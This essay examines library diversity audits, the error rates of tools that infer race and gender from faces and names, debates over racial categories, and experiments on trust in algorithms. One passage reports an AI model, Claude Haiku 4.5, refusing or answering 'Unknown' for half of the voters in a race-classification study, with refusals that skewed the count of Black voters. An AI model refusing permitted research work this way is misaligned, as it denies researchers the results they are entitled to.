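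The same document reports that collectionHQ's count of diversity items rose from 363,000 to more than 400,000 in a year. The library pointed out that the purchases prompted by the audits accounted for only part of the increase, since its staff buy books by and about minority groups every day. Another possible reason, which the document does not discuss, is that the database behind collectionHQ keeps taking in new titles, so a book that sat on a Seattle shelf all year could have entered the count halfway through. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the old list of holdings through the new database. The count also comes without the total size of the collection, so it can't show whether the diverse share rose.

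### When the software gets books wrong

So far the auditors have agreed about every book. Real software makes mistakes, and two rates describe them. Sensitivity is the share of the books that belong in a category that the software finds. Specificity is the share of the books that don't belong that it correctly leaves out. Then

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

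Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, and 1,000 of the 10,000 titles really belong. It finds 700 of them and misses 300. It also wrongly flags 450 of the other 9,000 (5%). The audit reports 1,150 titles, or 11.5%. That is close to the true 10%, but 39% of the flagged titles are wrong. These errors would show up in the list of titles but not in the total, which may be all that a board member sees.

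If the true share is 20% instead, the software correctly flags 1,400 titles, wrongly flags 400, and reports 18%. The same tool therefore overstates the diversity of the first collection and understates that of the second. A library that doubled its true share from 10% to 20% would see its score rise only from 11.5% to 18%. At a true share of one in seven, the two kinds of error cancel and the score is correct.

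Anyone who knows the error rates can correct the score by rearranging the formula. In this example, the true share is (measured share − 0.05) / 0.65. None of the three main vendors appears to publish these rates.

Baker County's report does let us set a limit on the rate of false alarms. Ingram put 192 of the 46,727 items, about 0.4%, under Muslim Interest. If the software had wrongly put 5% of the items in that category, it would have flagged more than 2,300, so its false-alarm rate there must be about 0.4% or lower. That is a good sign, though a rate of 0.2% would still account for nearly half of the 192. The report doesn't let us set a similar limit on how many books the audit missed.

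Missed books can also distort comparisons between libraries. Novels often carry only genre headings, so suppose the software finds half of the novels that should count and 90% of the nonfiction, with no false positives. Suppose also that at each of two libraries, 20% of the fiction and 20% of the nonfiction should count. If one library's collection is 80% fiction and the other's is 40%, the first will score 11.6% and the second 14.8%. Applying the same rule to both doesn't remove the error from the comparison. Baker County's adult fiction scored 11.5% and its adult nonfiction 14.5%, and the report can't show how much of that gap comes from the books and how much from the headings.

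The score can also leave out books that the software can't match. Gates and colleagues reported that Ingram could match 62% of Erie County's circulating print collection and identified 11% as diverse. If that means 11% of the matched books, the figure for the whole collection depends on the other 38%. It would be about 9% if the unmatched books were diverse half as often as the matched ones, and about 15% if they were diverse twice as often.

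### Checking with a small sample

Before the vendors' tools existed, the library in Clinton and Macomb townships, Michigan, audited a random sample from each section by hand. According to Gates and colleagues, it chose sample sizes for a 95% confidence level and a 5% margin of error. For a large section, the standard formula gives about 385 books. If 15% of such a sample is diverse, the section's true share is probably between 11% and 19%. Narrowing that range to one point either way would take about 4,900 books. A small sample can therefore reveal a big gap, but finding a small gap takes many more books, and sampling doesn't resolve disagreement over which books count as diverse.

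*Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples* (Keswani and Celis, 2021) presents DivScore, an algorithm that estimates one group's share of an unlabelled collection minus the other's. It starts from a few labelled examples, such as 25 photographs of women and 25 of men. It computes how similar the collection's items are, on average, to each set of examples, rescales the two averages using the similarities within and between the sets, and subtracts one from the other. Google's top 100 images of chief executives in 2019 showed about 11 women and 89 men, for example, so the true difference is 0.11 − 0.89, or −0.78.

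Keswani and Celis tested DivScore on 1,270 portraits of parliamentarians from six countries. They built collections of 500 portraits with known make-up and repeated each test 100 times with 50 labelled examples. For gender, DivScore was close to the truth throughout. For skin tone it was right on average, but individual estimates varied widely, because the image features separated light skin from dark much less well than they separated men from women. Two auditors using the same photographs and algorithm could have reported quite different skin-tone scores just by picking different examples. When Keswani and Celis chose the examples that best separated the groups, the estimates became steadier but were off on average.

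A random sample of 50 images from the collection itself did better on skin tone than DivScore with random examples. Keswani and Celis reject random sampling as impractical because every new or changing collection needs a new sample. That is a fair objection for someone auditing thousands of image searches, but it matters less for a library with one collection, where a hand-labelled random sample is probably the better check. Keswani and Celis tested their method on pictures and tweets, not books.

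The paper also uses two of the three concepts of diversity. According to its introduction, a dataset should represent the groups in the underlying population. But the ideal score is zero, which means a 50–50 split whatever the population's makeup.

### Has anyone run several audits on one collection?

The direct test would be to run the same books through several tools in the same month and compare the results. No published study seems to have done this with the commercial library tools, though libraries often have the opportunity. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, 15 respondents said their library had used more than one audit. Seattle Public Library hired three vendors, but its report to its board gives an overall count only from collectionHQ.

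Studies of academic libraries have come closer to testing this. Phelps (2021) checked the Black studies books of one group of libraries against three lists, of 550, 155 and 100 titles. Gonzalez (2023) studied the University of West Florida's library in three ways: counting books in certain parts of the classification, checking lists of recommended and prize-winning books, and having staff categorise a year's purchases. These methods measure different things. A checklist gives the share of the list that the library owns, while sorting the purchases gives the share of new books that qualify. A library could own every prize-winner on a list and still have few qualifying books overall.

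Comparisons over time have a similar problem, because the method can change along with the books. *Now what?*, an article about a small academic library, describes a new, smaller audit done several years after the first to see whether changes in buying had worked. According to the article's abstract, researchers seldom compare several audits of a collection. In Cedar Rapids, too, both the books and the method changed before the final round.

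A proper comparison would have to use books that every tool covers, or it would measure the tools' coverage instead of how they classify books. It would also need a set of books that people had read and sorted by hand. Even that would be an imperfect standard, because the staff who sorted books for Gonzalez did not always agree on the categories or on which books belonged in them.

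## Can software sort people by race and gender without taking a position?

Ingram counts books on any subject by authors from its chosen groups, so someone at Ingram has to decide which authors belong to those groups. Audits of advertisements, news sources and job applicants also sort people. Software does this by using a face, name or biography to assign a label such as "Black" or "female". The label could mean how a person describes themselves, how strangers see them, or what an official record lists. These don't always agree, so whoever builds or uses the tool has to pick one, often without saying so.

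### Faces in advertisements

In their advertising study, An and Kwak ran the 73 brands' pictures through Face++, which gave each face a gender, a race and a smile score from 0 to 100, along with a measure of confidence. They threw out images where the confidence was below 0.7. They then counted appearances, so a model in ten pictures counted ten times.

An and Kwak found that Asian or Black models made up about 5% of appearances in Expedia's Instagram pictures and 49% in Nike's Facebook pictures. Women's smiles scored 55.6 on average and men's 42.8. When a man and a woman appeared together, they were the same race more often than expected by chance. An and Kwak calculated the chance rate by shuffling the models among the pictures 1,000 times, keeping the number of men and women in each picture the same.

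To get these numbers, An and Kwak had to assume that every face belongs to one of two genders and one of three races. Face++ had no label for Latino, Native American or mixed-race models, who would have been labeled White, Asian or Black, or excluded because the software's confidence was low. An and Kwak took care to print the group names in a different typeface, to show that "Black male" meant "inferred as Black male by Face++".

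Appearance is a reasonable thing to measure in advertising, because viewers see the models and usually know nothing else about them. But it is a poor match for the census benchmark, in which people report their own race. An and Kwak's rescaled census figures also left out everyone who had not chosen White, Black or Asian. Face++ could not exclude such people from the pictures. Some of the surplus Asian models may therefore be people who would describe themselves differently, though An and Kwak suggest that the brands were trying to appeal to Asian customers.

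An earlier comparison had found Face++ more than 90% accurate on gender and race. If that held for advertisements, it misclassified fewer than one face in ten, which could not explain all of Instagram's 11-point surplus of Asian models. Errors alone could explain the 5.5-point shortfall of Black models only if the program had missed more than a third of the Black faces. That seems unlikely, but An and Kwak do not report checking the program's accuracy on a sample of the advertisements.

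### Which faces the software gets wrong

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes two tests that made this well known. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs got the gender of dark-skinned women wrong up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for light-skinned men. In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested commercial services on photographs grouped by gender hashtag. The services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), two systems disagreed about the gender of Scheuerman, who is a man.

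Training a program on more photographs of dark-skinned women might help it recognise them, but a program with only two gender labels can't classify non-binary people correctly, however many photographs of them it is trained on. Keyes's *The Misgendering Machines* (2018) examined how researchers in this field define gender and found that the two-label model was the norm. Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people* gives the figures. Of 58 papers from 30 years of research, more than 90% treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable.

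These programs are now old, but newer ones still do much better on some groups than on others. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports a classifier that recognised 94.7% of Black faces, 90.4% of White ones, 83.7% of Asian ones, 70.7% of Indian ones and 13.6% of those in the category "Other". The last figure is so low partly because the training data had few such faces. The category is also hard to learn, because the people in it may have nothing in common except that they fit none of the other labels.

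*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on about 2,000 faces, split evenly among seven racial groups. The best model got 69.3% right, and all of them did poorly on Latino and Southeast Asian faces. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. But an answer counted as right if it matched the label people had given the photograph, and those people were also judging by appearance.

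Accuracy was above 90% with three racial labels, 81% with five and 69% with seven. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different programs and photographs. Still, sorting people into fewer labels is easier, so a buyer who chooses a tool on accuracy alone may end up with the crudest categories.

### What a name can show

Most tools that classify people by name look the name up in a reference list. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) gives the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and gets the other 23% wrong. The label also depends on which list the tool uses, because Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy.

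Lockhart and colleagues surveyed scholars who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals from 2015 to 2020. They compared the gender and race that 19,924 scholars reported with the output of four gender tools and four race tools. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, misgendered only 4.6% of people overall, but its error rate was 3.5 times as high for women as for men. It misgendered 13% of Chinese men, 43% of Chinese women, 57% of transgender people (most of them also non-binary) and, necessarily, all the non-binary scholars.

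Some of these errors come from information that the name has lost. Two Mandarin names, one masculine and one feminine, both become "Zhang Wei" in Latin letters, and more data cannot recover the difference. Because of slavery, many Black and White Americans share surnames. The best race tool correctly classified 86% of scholars overall, but misclassified more than half of those who were Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern or North African. Parents' education also affected the tool's error rate, but in opposite directions for Black and Indian scholars, so a single correction would not work for everyone.

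Researchers often try to avoid such mistakes by keeping only the names a tool is confident about. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that this drops more people from Asian countries and raises the overall error rate when dropped names count as errors. Kozlowski and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, found that a confidence cut-off can undercount Black authors.

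Language models now do the same job. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) compared three of them with older tools. Their main test used 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where people can state their race when they register. They chose the sample so that exactly a quarter were Black. The table shows the share of Black voters implied by the labels from four of the tools.

| What the tool used | Voters labelled | Correct labels | Correct labels for Black voters | Implied Black share (true: 25%) |
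|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname (WRU) | 99.9% | 63.5% | 16.7% | 5.5% |
| Surname and neighbourhood (WRU) | 99.6% | 74.1% | 62.8% | 22.7% |
| Full name (pyethnicity) | 100% | 78.5% | 64.1% | 22.2% |
| Full name and country (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 50.5% | 89.3% | 67.2% | 9.7% |

The accuracy columns leave out the 2,000 voters who gave another answer, such as American Indian or multiracial, because none of the tools could return those answers.

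Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had the most accurate labels but produced the second-worst count. For half the voters, it refused or answered "Unknown". It skipped 75% of the Black voters but only 18% of the Hispanic ones, so Black voters nearly disappeared from the total. Its accuracy also came from skipping hard names. On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time and Haiku 89.3%. Refusals also depended on how the request was worded, and one version led Haiku to refuse 99% of names. Declining to label people changed the count more than most of the wrong labels did, so it was not a neutral choice.

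A tool can estimate a group's share accurately without labelling each person correctly. If pyethnicity gives a voter a 40% chance of being Black, a researcher can count that voter as 0.4 of a Black voter and add up the fractions. Pipal and colleagues found that this came within 0.3 percentage points of the true share. The method works only when the probabilities are accurate for the people being counted. With probabilities from surnames alone, it was off by 10 points. A tool trained on American voters may also do badly on a library's authors, who come from many countries. One such tool, rethnicity, was 73.7% accurate on the voters but 55.8% accurate on political scientists from around the world.

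### Biographies and Nella Larsen

A biography may include what the person has said about themselves, which seems to make it better evidence, but many biographies don't mention race. For another test, Pipal and colleagues had a research assistant look up 300 political scientists in public sources such as university profiles. The assistant couldn't determine the race of 63. A second person repeated the work for 75 of the 300, and the two agreed on race in 86.7% of the cases they could code and on gender in 97.1%. So the human judgements that researchers use to check software are uncertain too, at least for race.

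A person's racial label may be unclear even when their life is well documented. Walsh and colleagues use an example from the scholars Richard Jean So and Edwin Roland, the 1920s American novelist Nella Larsen. People today usually describe Larsen as Black, but in the 1920s they often used "mulatta", a now-offensive term from a different system of racial categories. A program could therefore label her differently depending on whether it read reviews from the 1920s or a modern encyclopedia, even if it read its source correctly.

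Today's label makes sense for a library checking whether its readers can find Black writers, but a historian studying how publishers treated Larsen at the time may need the older one.

### Race as a relation

In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) object to the idea that race is a fixed attribute of a person. They describe it as "a structural, institutional, and relational phenomenon". On this view, race is more like being a tenant than being tall. Your height would be the same on a desert island, but you couldn't be a tenant there without a landlord and rules about property. Race likewise exists because censuses, laws and employers have sorted people into groups and treated them differently.

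Hanna and colleagues don't conclude that race is unreal or that researchers should replace it with something else. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) proposed letting software find "race-like" groups from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues reject this, arguing that people would still treat each other according to race and that readers would interpret the new groups as races anyway.

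The view of Hanna and colleagues does imply that a racial label depends on who assigned it and why. They point to the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica compared Black and White defendants using records from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had decided each person's race.

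They also argue that treating race as an attribute draws attention away from the institutions that create inequality. A count of authors might show that few are Black, but it can't show whether agents, publishers or librarians are responsible. This limits what a count can explain, but it isn't a good reason to stop counting. We can count tenants even though being a tenant is a relation to a landlord, and we would need to count them to find out whether landlords treat them badly. Hanna and colleagues accept that measuring race matters for finding out whether a system harms some groups more than others.

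Fairness researchers haven't agreed on which racial categories to use. For *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) read 60 fairness papers that mention race, from the first three years of the conference now called FAccT. Twenty-four used specific racial categories, with 14 different schemes among them. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, compared only Black and White people or close equivalents. None of the papers used the exact categories of the US census. One used three schemes for different results without explaining why.

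Only 9 of the 24 papers gave any reason for their categories. Some reasons were practical, such as that the data came with those categories or that an algorithm could handle only two groups. Only three papers disclosed how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, one under "other", and one left them out.

Using different schemes isn't a mistake in itself, because different questions may need different groups. But readers can't judge whether a scheme suits the question if researchers don't explain it. One person did all the coding for Abdu and colleagues' study, which looked at one conference's early years, and practice may be better now.

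### The audit that Boulder abandoned

In late 2020, six librarians at the University of Colorado Boulder began designing a diversity audit of the university's printed books, but decided against it. *Beyond the Diversity Audit* (Rybin Koob, Aguilera and colleagues, 2023) explains why.

They first thought about auditing subjects. The official headings seemed too limited, so they considered having software look for themes in publishers' summaries and tables of contents, starting with English Romantic literature. But they doubted that the software could distinguish a book that takes a Western view from one that discusses Western material to criticise it.

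Auditing authors was no easier. The librarians could have matched surnames to census data, but that works badly for Black Americans and for women, who more often change their names. Using photographs would have required a librarian to judge each author's race by appearance. Many academic authors have no biography online. The librarians also knew that #OwnVoices, a label for books whose author shares a marginalised identity with the main character, had put pressure on some authors to disclose their sexuality. A survey would have let authors answer for themselves, but many were dead and few of the others were likely to reply.

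The librarians then asked why they needed an audit at all. Professors write most academic books, most professors are white, and the librarians thought it obvious that the collection reflected this. In their view, an audit would have implied that this was still in doubt. Instead, they wrote a workbook for the staff who choose books. Its questions include whether a book is for a community or only about it, and which publishers receive the library's money.

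Their objections to the methods are strong and supported by the error rates above, but their claim to already know the answer is weaker. Part of their evidence was that 85% of the library's faculty were "White/Unknown", a figure the university got by sorting its staff by race and combining White people with those whose race it didn't know. Knowing that a collection is mostly white also doesn't show which subjects have the biggest gaps, or whether the workbook improves anything.

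The librarians argue that colleagues of colour had already described the problem, and ask, "do we really need quantitative data in order to believe them?" The question is fair for colleagues who share the librarians' view, but it won't persuade anyone else.

### Why measuring inequality needs categories

Walsh and colleagues cite a study by So and Gus Wezerek, which found that white writers wrote more than 95% of the most widely held books that mainstream American publishers released between 1950 and 2018. Nobody could have found this without deciding which writers were white. Critics of these tools depend on categories too. Lockhart and colleagues needed people's self-reported gender and ethnicity to show that a tool fails Chinese women.

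Benthall and Haynes describe a dilemma in which a system that ignores race will reproduce the inequality already in its data, but one that uses race relies on categories that are themselves unequal. Upturn's *Imperfect Inferences* (2022) describes a similar dispute over whether companies should infer their customers' race to check for discrimination. Sceptics question the accuracy of the inferences and the use of the categories, and they worry that companies will adjust an algorithm when a larger change is necessary.

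Even if a study needs categories, a program may not be the right way to assign them. Lockhart and colleagues recommend choosing a method that fits the research question. Names are good evidence in a study of whether journal editors treat authors with East Asian names differently, because the editors see the names too. *Race- and gender-based under-representation of creative contributors* measures how the public perceives artists, partly because people can discriminate based on what they perceive. Neither method is suited to finding out how authors identify themselves.

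Asking people directly would be better, but it isn't always possible. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* uses names because a survey wasn't feasible at that scale, and acknowledges that names can't reveal how anyone identifies. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) is stricter. It argues that nobody can estimate a name tool's error rate in a new setting without self-reports from the people concerned, so nobody should take the tool's results seriously without them. A sample survey could provide those self-reports without asking everyone, if enough of the sample replied.

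Pipal and colleagues provide the best evidence that imperfect inference can still reveal inequality. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. When they gave each voter a single racial label, every tool understated the gap, by 36% to 65%, because each labelled group included people of other races. BIRDiE, a method that estimates race and party together from probabilities based on name and county, gave a gap of 54.1 points. It assumes that name and party are unrelated among people of the same race in the same place. The researchers found no sign that this was false in their sample, though their test was limited.

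Errors can exaggerate a gap as well as hide it. Haiku's labels more than doubled the difference in average age between White and Black voters, from 4.3 years to 10.3, mostly because of which voters it skipped.

Estimating totals this way also lets an audit avoid attaching a guessed race to anyone's name. That matters because, as Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) argue, collecting demographic data can create risks for individuals and communities. The method only works for totals, though. A library that wants to list its books by Black authors for readers needs a label for each author, and the best evidence for that label is what authors have chosen to say publicly about themselves.

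## Why are the tools described as objective, and do people believe it?

Companies that sell library audits seldom call them objective. The word is in neither collectionHQ's 2022 tip sheet for customers nor OverDrive's *Diversity Audits for Schools*, a page that offers schools free audits. The vendors prefer phrases such as "evidence-based" and "data-driven", which suggest that a score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In experiments, many people rely more on a number when they think an algorithm produced it. Librarians, who know more about how the audits work, are more divided.

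### What the vendors' phrases refer to

Baker & Taylor (2021) announced that its tool would compare a library's collection with "industry-accepted diversity subjects". The phrase suggests that the book trade had already settled the list and the vendor wasn't taking a side. That is partly true, since the three main vendors' lists overlap a good deal, but they differ on subjects such as women and religion, so the trade has not accepted any single list. Library Journal's review of collectionHQ credits the topics to "extensive research", calls them "purposefully broad" and notes that Baker & Taylor itself selected the BISAC headings that count. Even full agreement within the trade wouldn't make the list even-handed, because many of the people who object to diversity audits are outside it.

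"Evidence-based" is a stronger phrase. Doctors use it for treatments that have done well in trials, and when collectionHQ launched the diversity tool, it called the tool an addition to its "evidence-based toolset". The company's main product uses a trademarked method, Evidence Based Stock Management, which analyses demand for a library's books and recommends how to respond. Borrowing records are good evidence of whether readers want a book, but the five sources in the tip sheet, such as headings and staff reviews, are records of somebody's judgement that a book is diverse. Those judgements may well be right about most books, but the result still depends on them. If a library adds its own titles to a topic, the total also includes the library's own opinion.

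"Data-driven" is the most modest of the three terms. Baker & Taylor used it for the tool's buying suggestions, according to Information Today's *Baker & Taylor Rolls Out Diversity Analysis Tool for Library Collections* (2021), and OverDrive promises schools a "more holistic, data-driven look" at their collections. The term is accurate if it means only that the tools are consistent, but people chose the headings and lists that make up OverDrive's data.

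Some customers have picked up this vocabulary. When collectionHQ announced its partner libraries in 2024, Deb Lambert of the Indianapolis Public Library said the tool let her library have "evidence-based conversations with our constituents and community leaders". Her comment shows how a phrase that fits borrowing records can end up in a public discussion about which groups a library represents. But collectionHQ chose the quotation for its own press release, so it isn't evidence that most librarians talk this way.

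The vendors also acknowledge that judgement is involved, sometimes in the same documents. The tip sheet describes the tool as a "first step" in finding titles to consider for an audit, which implies that staff still have to do the audit. Baker & Taylor's chief executive conceded that identifying such books can be subjective. collectionHQ's product page advertises a "powerful algorithm" and, a few lines later, an analysis "driven by the library community itself".

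Ingram relies more on expertise. Its marketing mentions "MLS-degreed librarians" (those with a master's degree in library science), and its audit depends on lists that such librarians maintain. In its *Developing and Defending Collections in Challenging Times*, Ingram declines to give books narrower age ranges than publishers do, because these "would be subjective" and would break its contracts. Yet for Ingram's own lists, its staff put titles into the broad age group they "deem appropriate". So Ingram avoids some judgements as too subjective but offers others as part of its service.

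OverDrive is the most open about its purpose. In a post introducing its audits, it wrote that it was committed to helping libraries "support social change". A count made for that purpose can still be accurate, but it is hard to call even-handed in a dispute with people who don't want the change.

Vendors are therefore offering two reasons to trust a score. One is mechanical objectivity, which means using fixed rules in place of personal judgement so that the result doesn't seem to depend on who produced it. The other is the skill of the people who made the lists. Vendors can claim some of each, but not both in full, because the more the experts' judgement improves the score, the less the score comes from the rules alone.

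### Hiring software that promises not to see race

Companies that sell hiring software make bolder claims. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) examines the marketing of Retorio, myInterview and HireVue, which sell software for assessing job interviews. It analyses passages from their websites and white papers that contain the words "bias", "diversity", "race" or "gender". Retorio described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color". HireVue claimed to reduce bias by "eliminating unreliable and inconsistent variables". myInterview suggested that its software could judge personality and skills without being influenced by a candidate's appearance.

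A library audit is supposed to be fair because it counts groups, and a blind hiring tool because it ignores them. Both can apply one rule to everyone, so consistency doesn't show which of them treats people fairly.

Retorio's description of its method also shows that the company takes groups into account. Its software estimates the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness. Retorio compares the average scores of Black and White people, men and women, and young and old people, and says it would adjust the scores if it found significant differences. To do this, someone has to label the people in the data by race, gender and age, and decide that the groups ought to have equal averages. That may be a good decision, but it is a moral one, and a company that believed the differences were real might decide otherwise.

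Drage and Mackereth object that a company cannot delete race and gender from a file like a phone number, because they are systems of power that affect a person's life and how others interpret their behaviour. Hanna and colleagues take a similar view of race and gender. A program that hides a candidate's gender may still consider her career break, her hobbies and the way she speaks, each of which may be related to gender. The employer's idea of a confident answer may also come from the men it hired before. In 2018, the press reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring program after the program found indirect signs of gender in CVs and used them against women.

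They also argue that these tools help to create the traits they are said to detect. When software labels a face "altruistic", it applies someone's idea of what altruism looks like, and an employer may then treat the label as a fact about the candidate. They cite two tests by journalists, which suggest that a tool with a fixed rule can still respond to the wrong things. Bavarian Broadcasting found that a candidate's clothes could change Retorio's assessment of their personality, and journalists at *MIT Technology Review* found that myInterview's assessment changed with the language of the interview.

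Their study analysed advertising and did not test the software, so it can't show how often the software treats anyone unfairly. They chose the three companies partly because journalists had already debunked some of the companies' claims. But they also looked at a list of ten leading video interview tools and found that five of the sellers claimed to reduce bias without giving evidence. By the time of the study, HireVue had stopped analysing video and analysed the words of candidates' answers instead.

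The critique is convincing against the claim that software can remove race and gender from hiring, but weaker against hiding names, which at least stops a recruiter from reacting to them. Censia, another company in the study, offers an "Anonymous Mode" that hides names, but concedes that it "isn't a silver bullet". The mode also switches off Censia's filter for gender diversity, so an employer has to choose between hiding gender and selecting for it.

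### Do people trust an algorithm more?

The best-known evidence that people believe the tools are objective comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). In its first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could change their answer. Half of them read that the estimate was the average guess of earlier participants, and half that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. The figure and its source were the same for both groups.

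Logg and colleagues measured the weight that people gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then moved to 153 would have gone halfway to the advice, a weight of 50%. The table shows the averages for this experiment and three others.

| What people estimated | Participants | Weight on advice "from people" | Weight on advice "from an algorithm" |
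|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 30% | 45% |
| A song's place in the charts | 215 | 21% | 37% |
| How much one person would like another on a date | 286 | 26% | 38% |
| A man's weight, mostly students | 102 | 35% | 50% |

In the two weight tasks and the dating task, the effect was a little over 0.4 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to medium. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and the researchers wrongly expected people to rely more on the human advice.

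People also preferred an algorithm's estimates to human ones. In an experiment with 403 participants, who could earn a bonus for accuracy, 88% of those choosing between an algorithm's estimate and another person's chose the algorithm's. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own, 66% chose the algorithm's.

Like the first experiment, a library audit presents many people's judgements, here headings and title lists, as a figure from software. Describing it that way might by itself make a board member trust the figure more. But the participants in the experiment were estimating things with a right answer, including what other people would like, whereas the share of a collection that is diverse has no right answer until somebody defines "diverse". According to Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), consumers generally hesitate to use algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. A phrase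 like "evidence-based" may help a vendor partly by making the task seem less subjective.

### When people think a decision is biased

In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people expect algorithms to treat everyone equally, so they are less likely to think an unequal result is biased when an algorithm produced it. Members of stigmatised groups shared this belief. The belief made people more likely to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against a result that might be discriminatory.

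Other researchers have found similar effects using different designs, which makes the finding more credible. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and they were less likely to hold the company legally liable. Companies also got less credit for reducing inequality if an algorithm had done it.

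If the same is true of libraries, people might not question a strange result. If an audit found few books of Muslim Interest, residents might conclude that the library owns few, when the reason is the vendor's list. They might be quicker to suspect the list if a named librarian had written it. None of these experiments used a library audit, so this is only a guess.

People can think an algorithm is more impartial than a person and still want a person to decide. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where a human resources manager chose whom to hire and one where an AI system did. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to 10 (the AI is), the average answer was 4.2. Yet 76.7% chose the manager, because they thought a person would give them a better chance. One complained that a machine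 "doesn't take into account my charm".

In a second study, Claudy and colleagues asked 369 people to choose between a human decision-maker they were told was biased and a program that ignored race and similar characteristics by design. When the bias was in the participants' favour, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when it was against them and 37% when they didn't know its direction. Because the program was impartial by design, the study shows more about what people want from an impartial machine than about whether they believe one exists.

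A third study, with 318 people, described an applicant whose profession either respected them or looked down on them. The share choosing an AI interviewer was 19.3% when the profession respected the applicant and 41.4% when it looked down on them. Claudy and colleagues describe people's preference for humans as reversing when they think about human bias, but even then most people in this study chose the human. The choices were also hypothetical, with no real job at stake.

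These results suggest that impartiality appeals most to people who expect a human to be against them. In a dispute over library books, those people may be residents who distrust the staff. They might accept a count by software more readily than one by a librarian, but only if they believe the software doesn't share the librarian's aims, which they may doubt because the library chose it.

### What newer studies add

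Most of these experiments were done before chatbots were widely used, and the participants read only a sentence or two about the algorithm. Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm was. The largest group, 42%, described a calculation or equation, and another 14% described a formula or some form of logic. One person wrote that it should give "the same result for the same input". People who have since used AI models, which can answer the same question in different ways, may no longer think of software like that.

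Two studies reported in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) show that beliefs about society also matter. Liberals and members of racial minorities rated affirmative algorithms, which favour groups that have been disadvantaged, as highly as fair algorithms, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. The disagreement came partly from different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised.

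A diversity audit is meant to find more books about groups that its makers consider neglected. Conservatives may therefore see it much as they see an affirmative algorithm, even though it doesn't make decisions about people. If so, assuring them that the software is consistent will not help much, because they object to its aim.

Lima (2025) tested whether explanations change people's views of discriminatory algorithms. Telling participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect. Telling them about systemic injustice made people from advantaged groups more negative about such algorithms and people from disadvantaged groups more positive. So a vendor that explained where its headings come from might not change public trust in the score, although the explanation would still help anyone who wanted to check it.

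### Why librarians are more doubtful

In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, 36 respondents (40%) said that vendors' audits were less or much less trustworthy than audits by a library's own staff. Most of the rest thought the two about equally trustworthy or trusted the vendors more. The profession is divided and has not generally rejected vendors' audits, but this result looks different from the 88% who preferred an algorithm's estimate to another person's.

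Judging by the percentage, about 90 people answered the question, but only 40 said their library had used a commercial audit, so more than half of the answers must have come from people whose libraries hadn't used one. Some of the trust and distrust may be a reaction to the vendors' reputation.

Librarians also know what goes into an audit. One interviewee who had worked with catalogue records told Walsh and colleagues, "I know how bad it can be". Others had seen the cookbook recommendations, and a librarian helping to test collectionHQ had noticed the problem with Amy Tan. Such experiences matter because, in earlier experiments cited by Logg and colleagues, people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake and forgave a person more easily. The participants in Logg and colleagues' own experiments hadn't seen the algorithm fail.

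The survey also differs from the experiments because librarians were comparing companies that sell books with colleagues and perhaps themselves, while participants in an experiment judge an anonymous algorithm that isn't tied to a sale. Librarians may therefore trust software in general but distrust a supplier that may have a conflict of interest.

Another possibility is that experts trust themselves too much. In their last experiment, Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. Two of the tasks were forecasts about world politics, such as when Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's, because the public gave it more weight.

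Librarians could be making the same mistake, but the experiment can't show that they are. Logg and colleagues knew how accurate the advice in their experiment was, but nobody has published accuracy figures for the audit tools. Distrusting a tool is a mistake only if it is at least as accurate as the staff, which a library could check with a hand-sorted sample.

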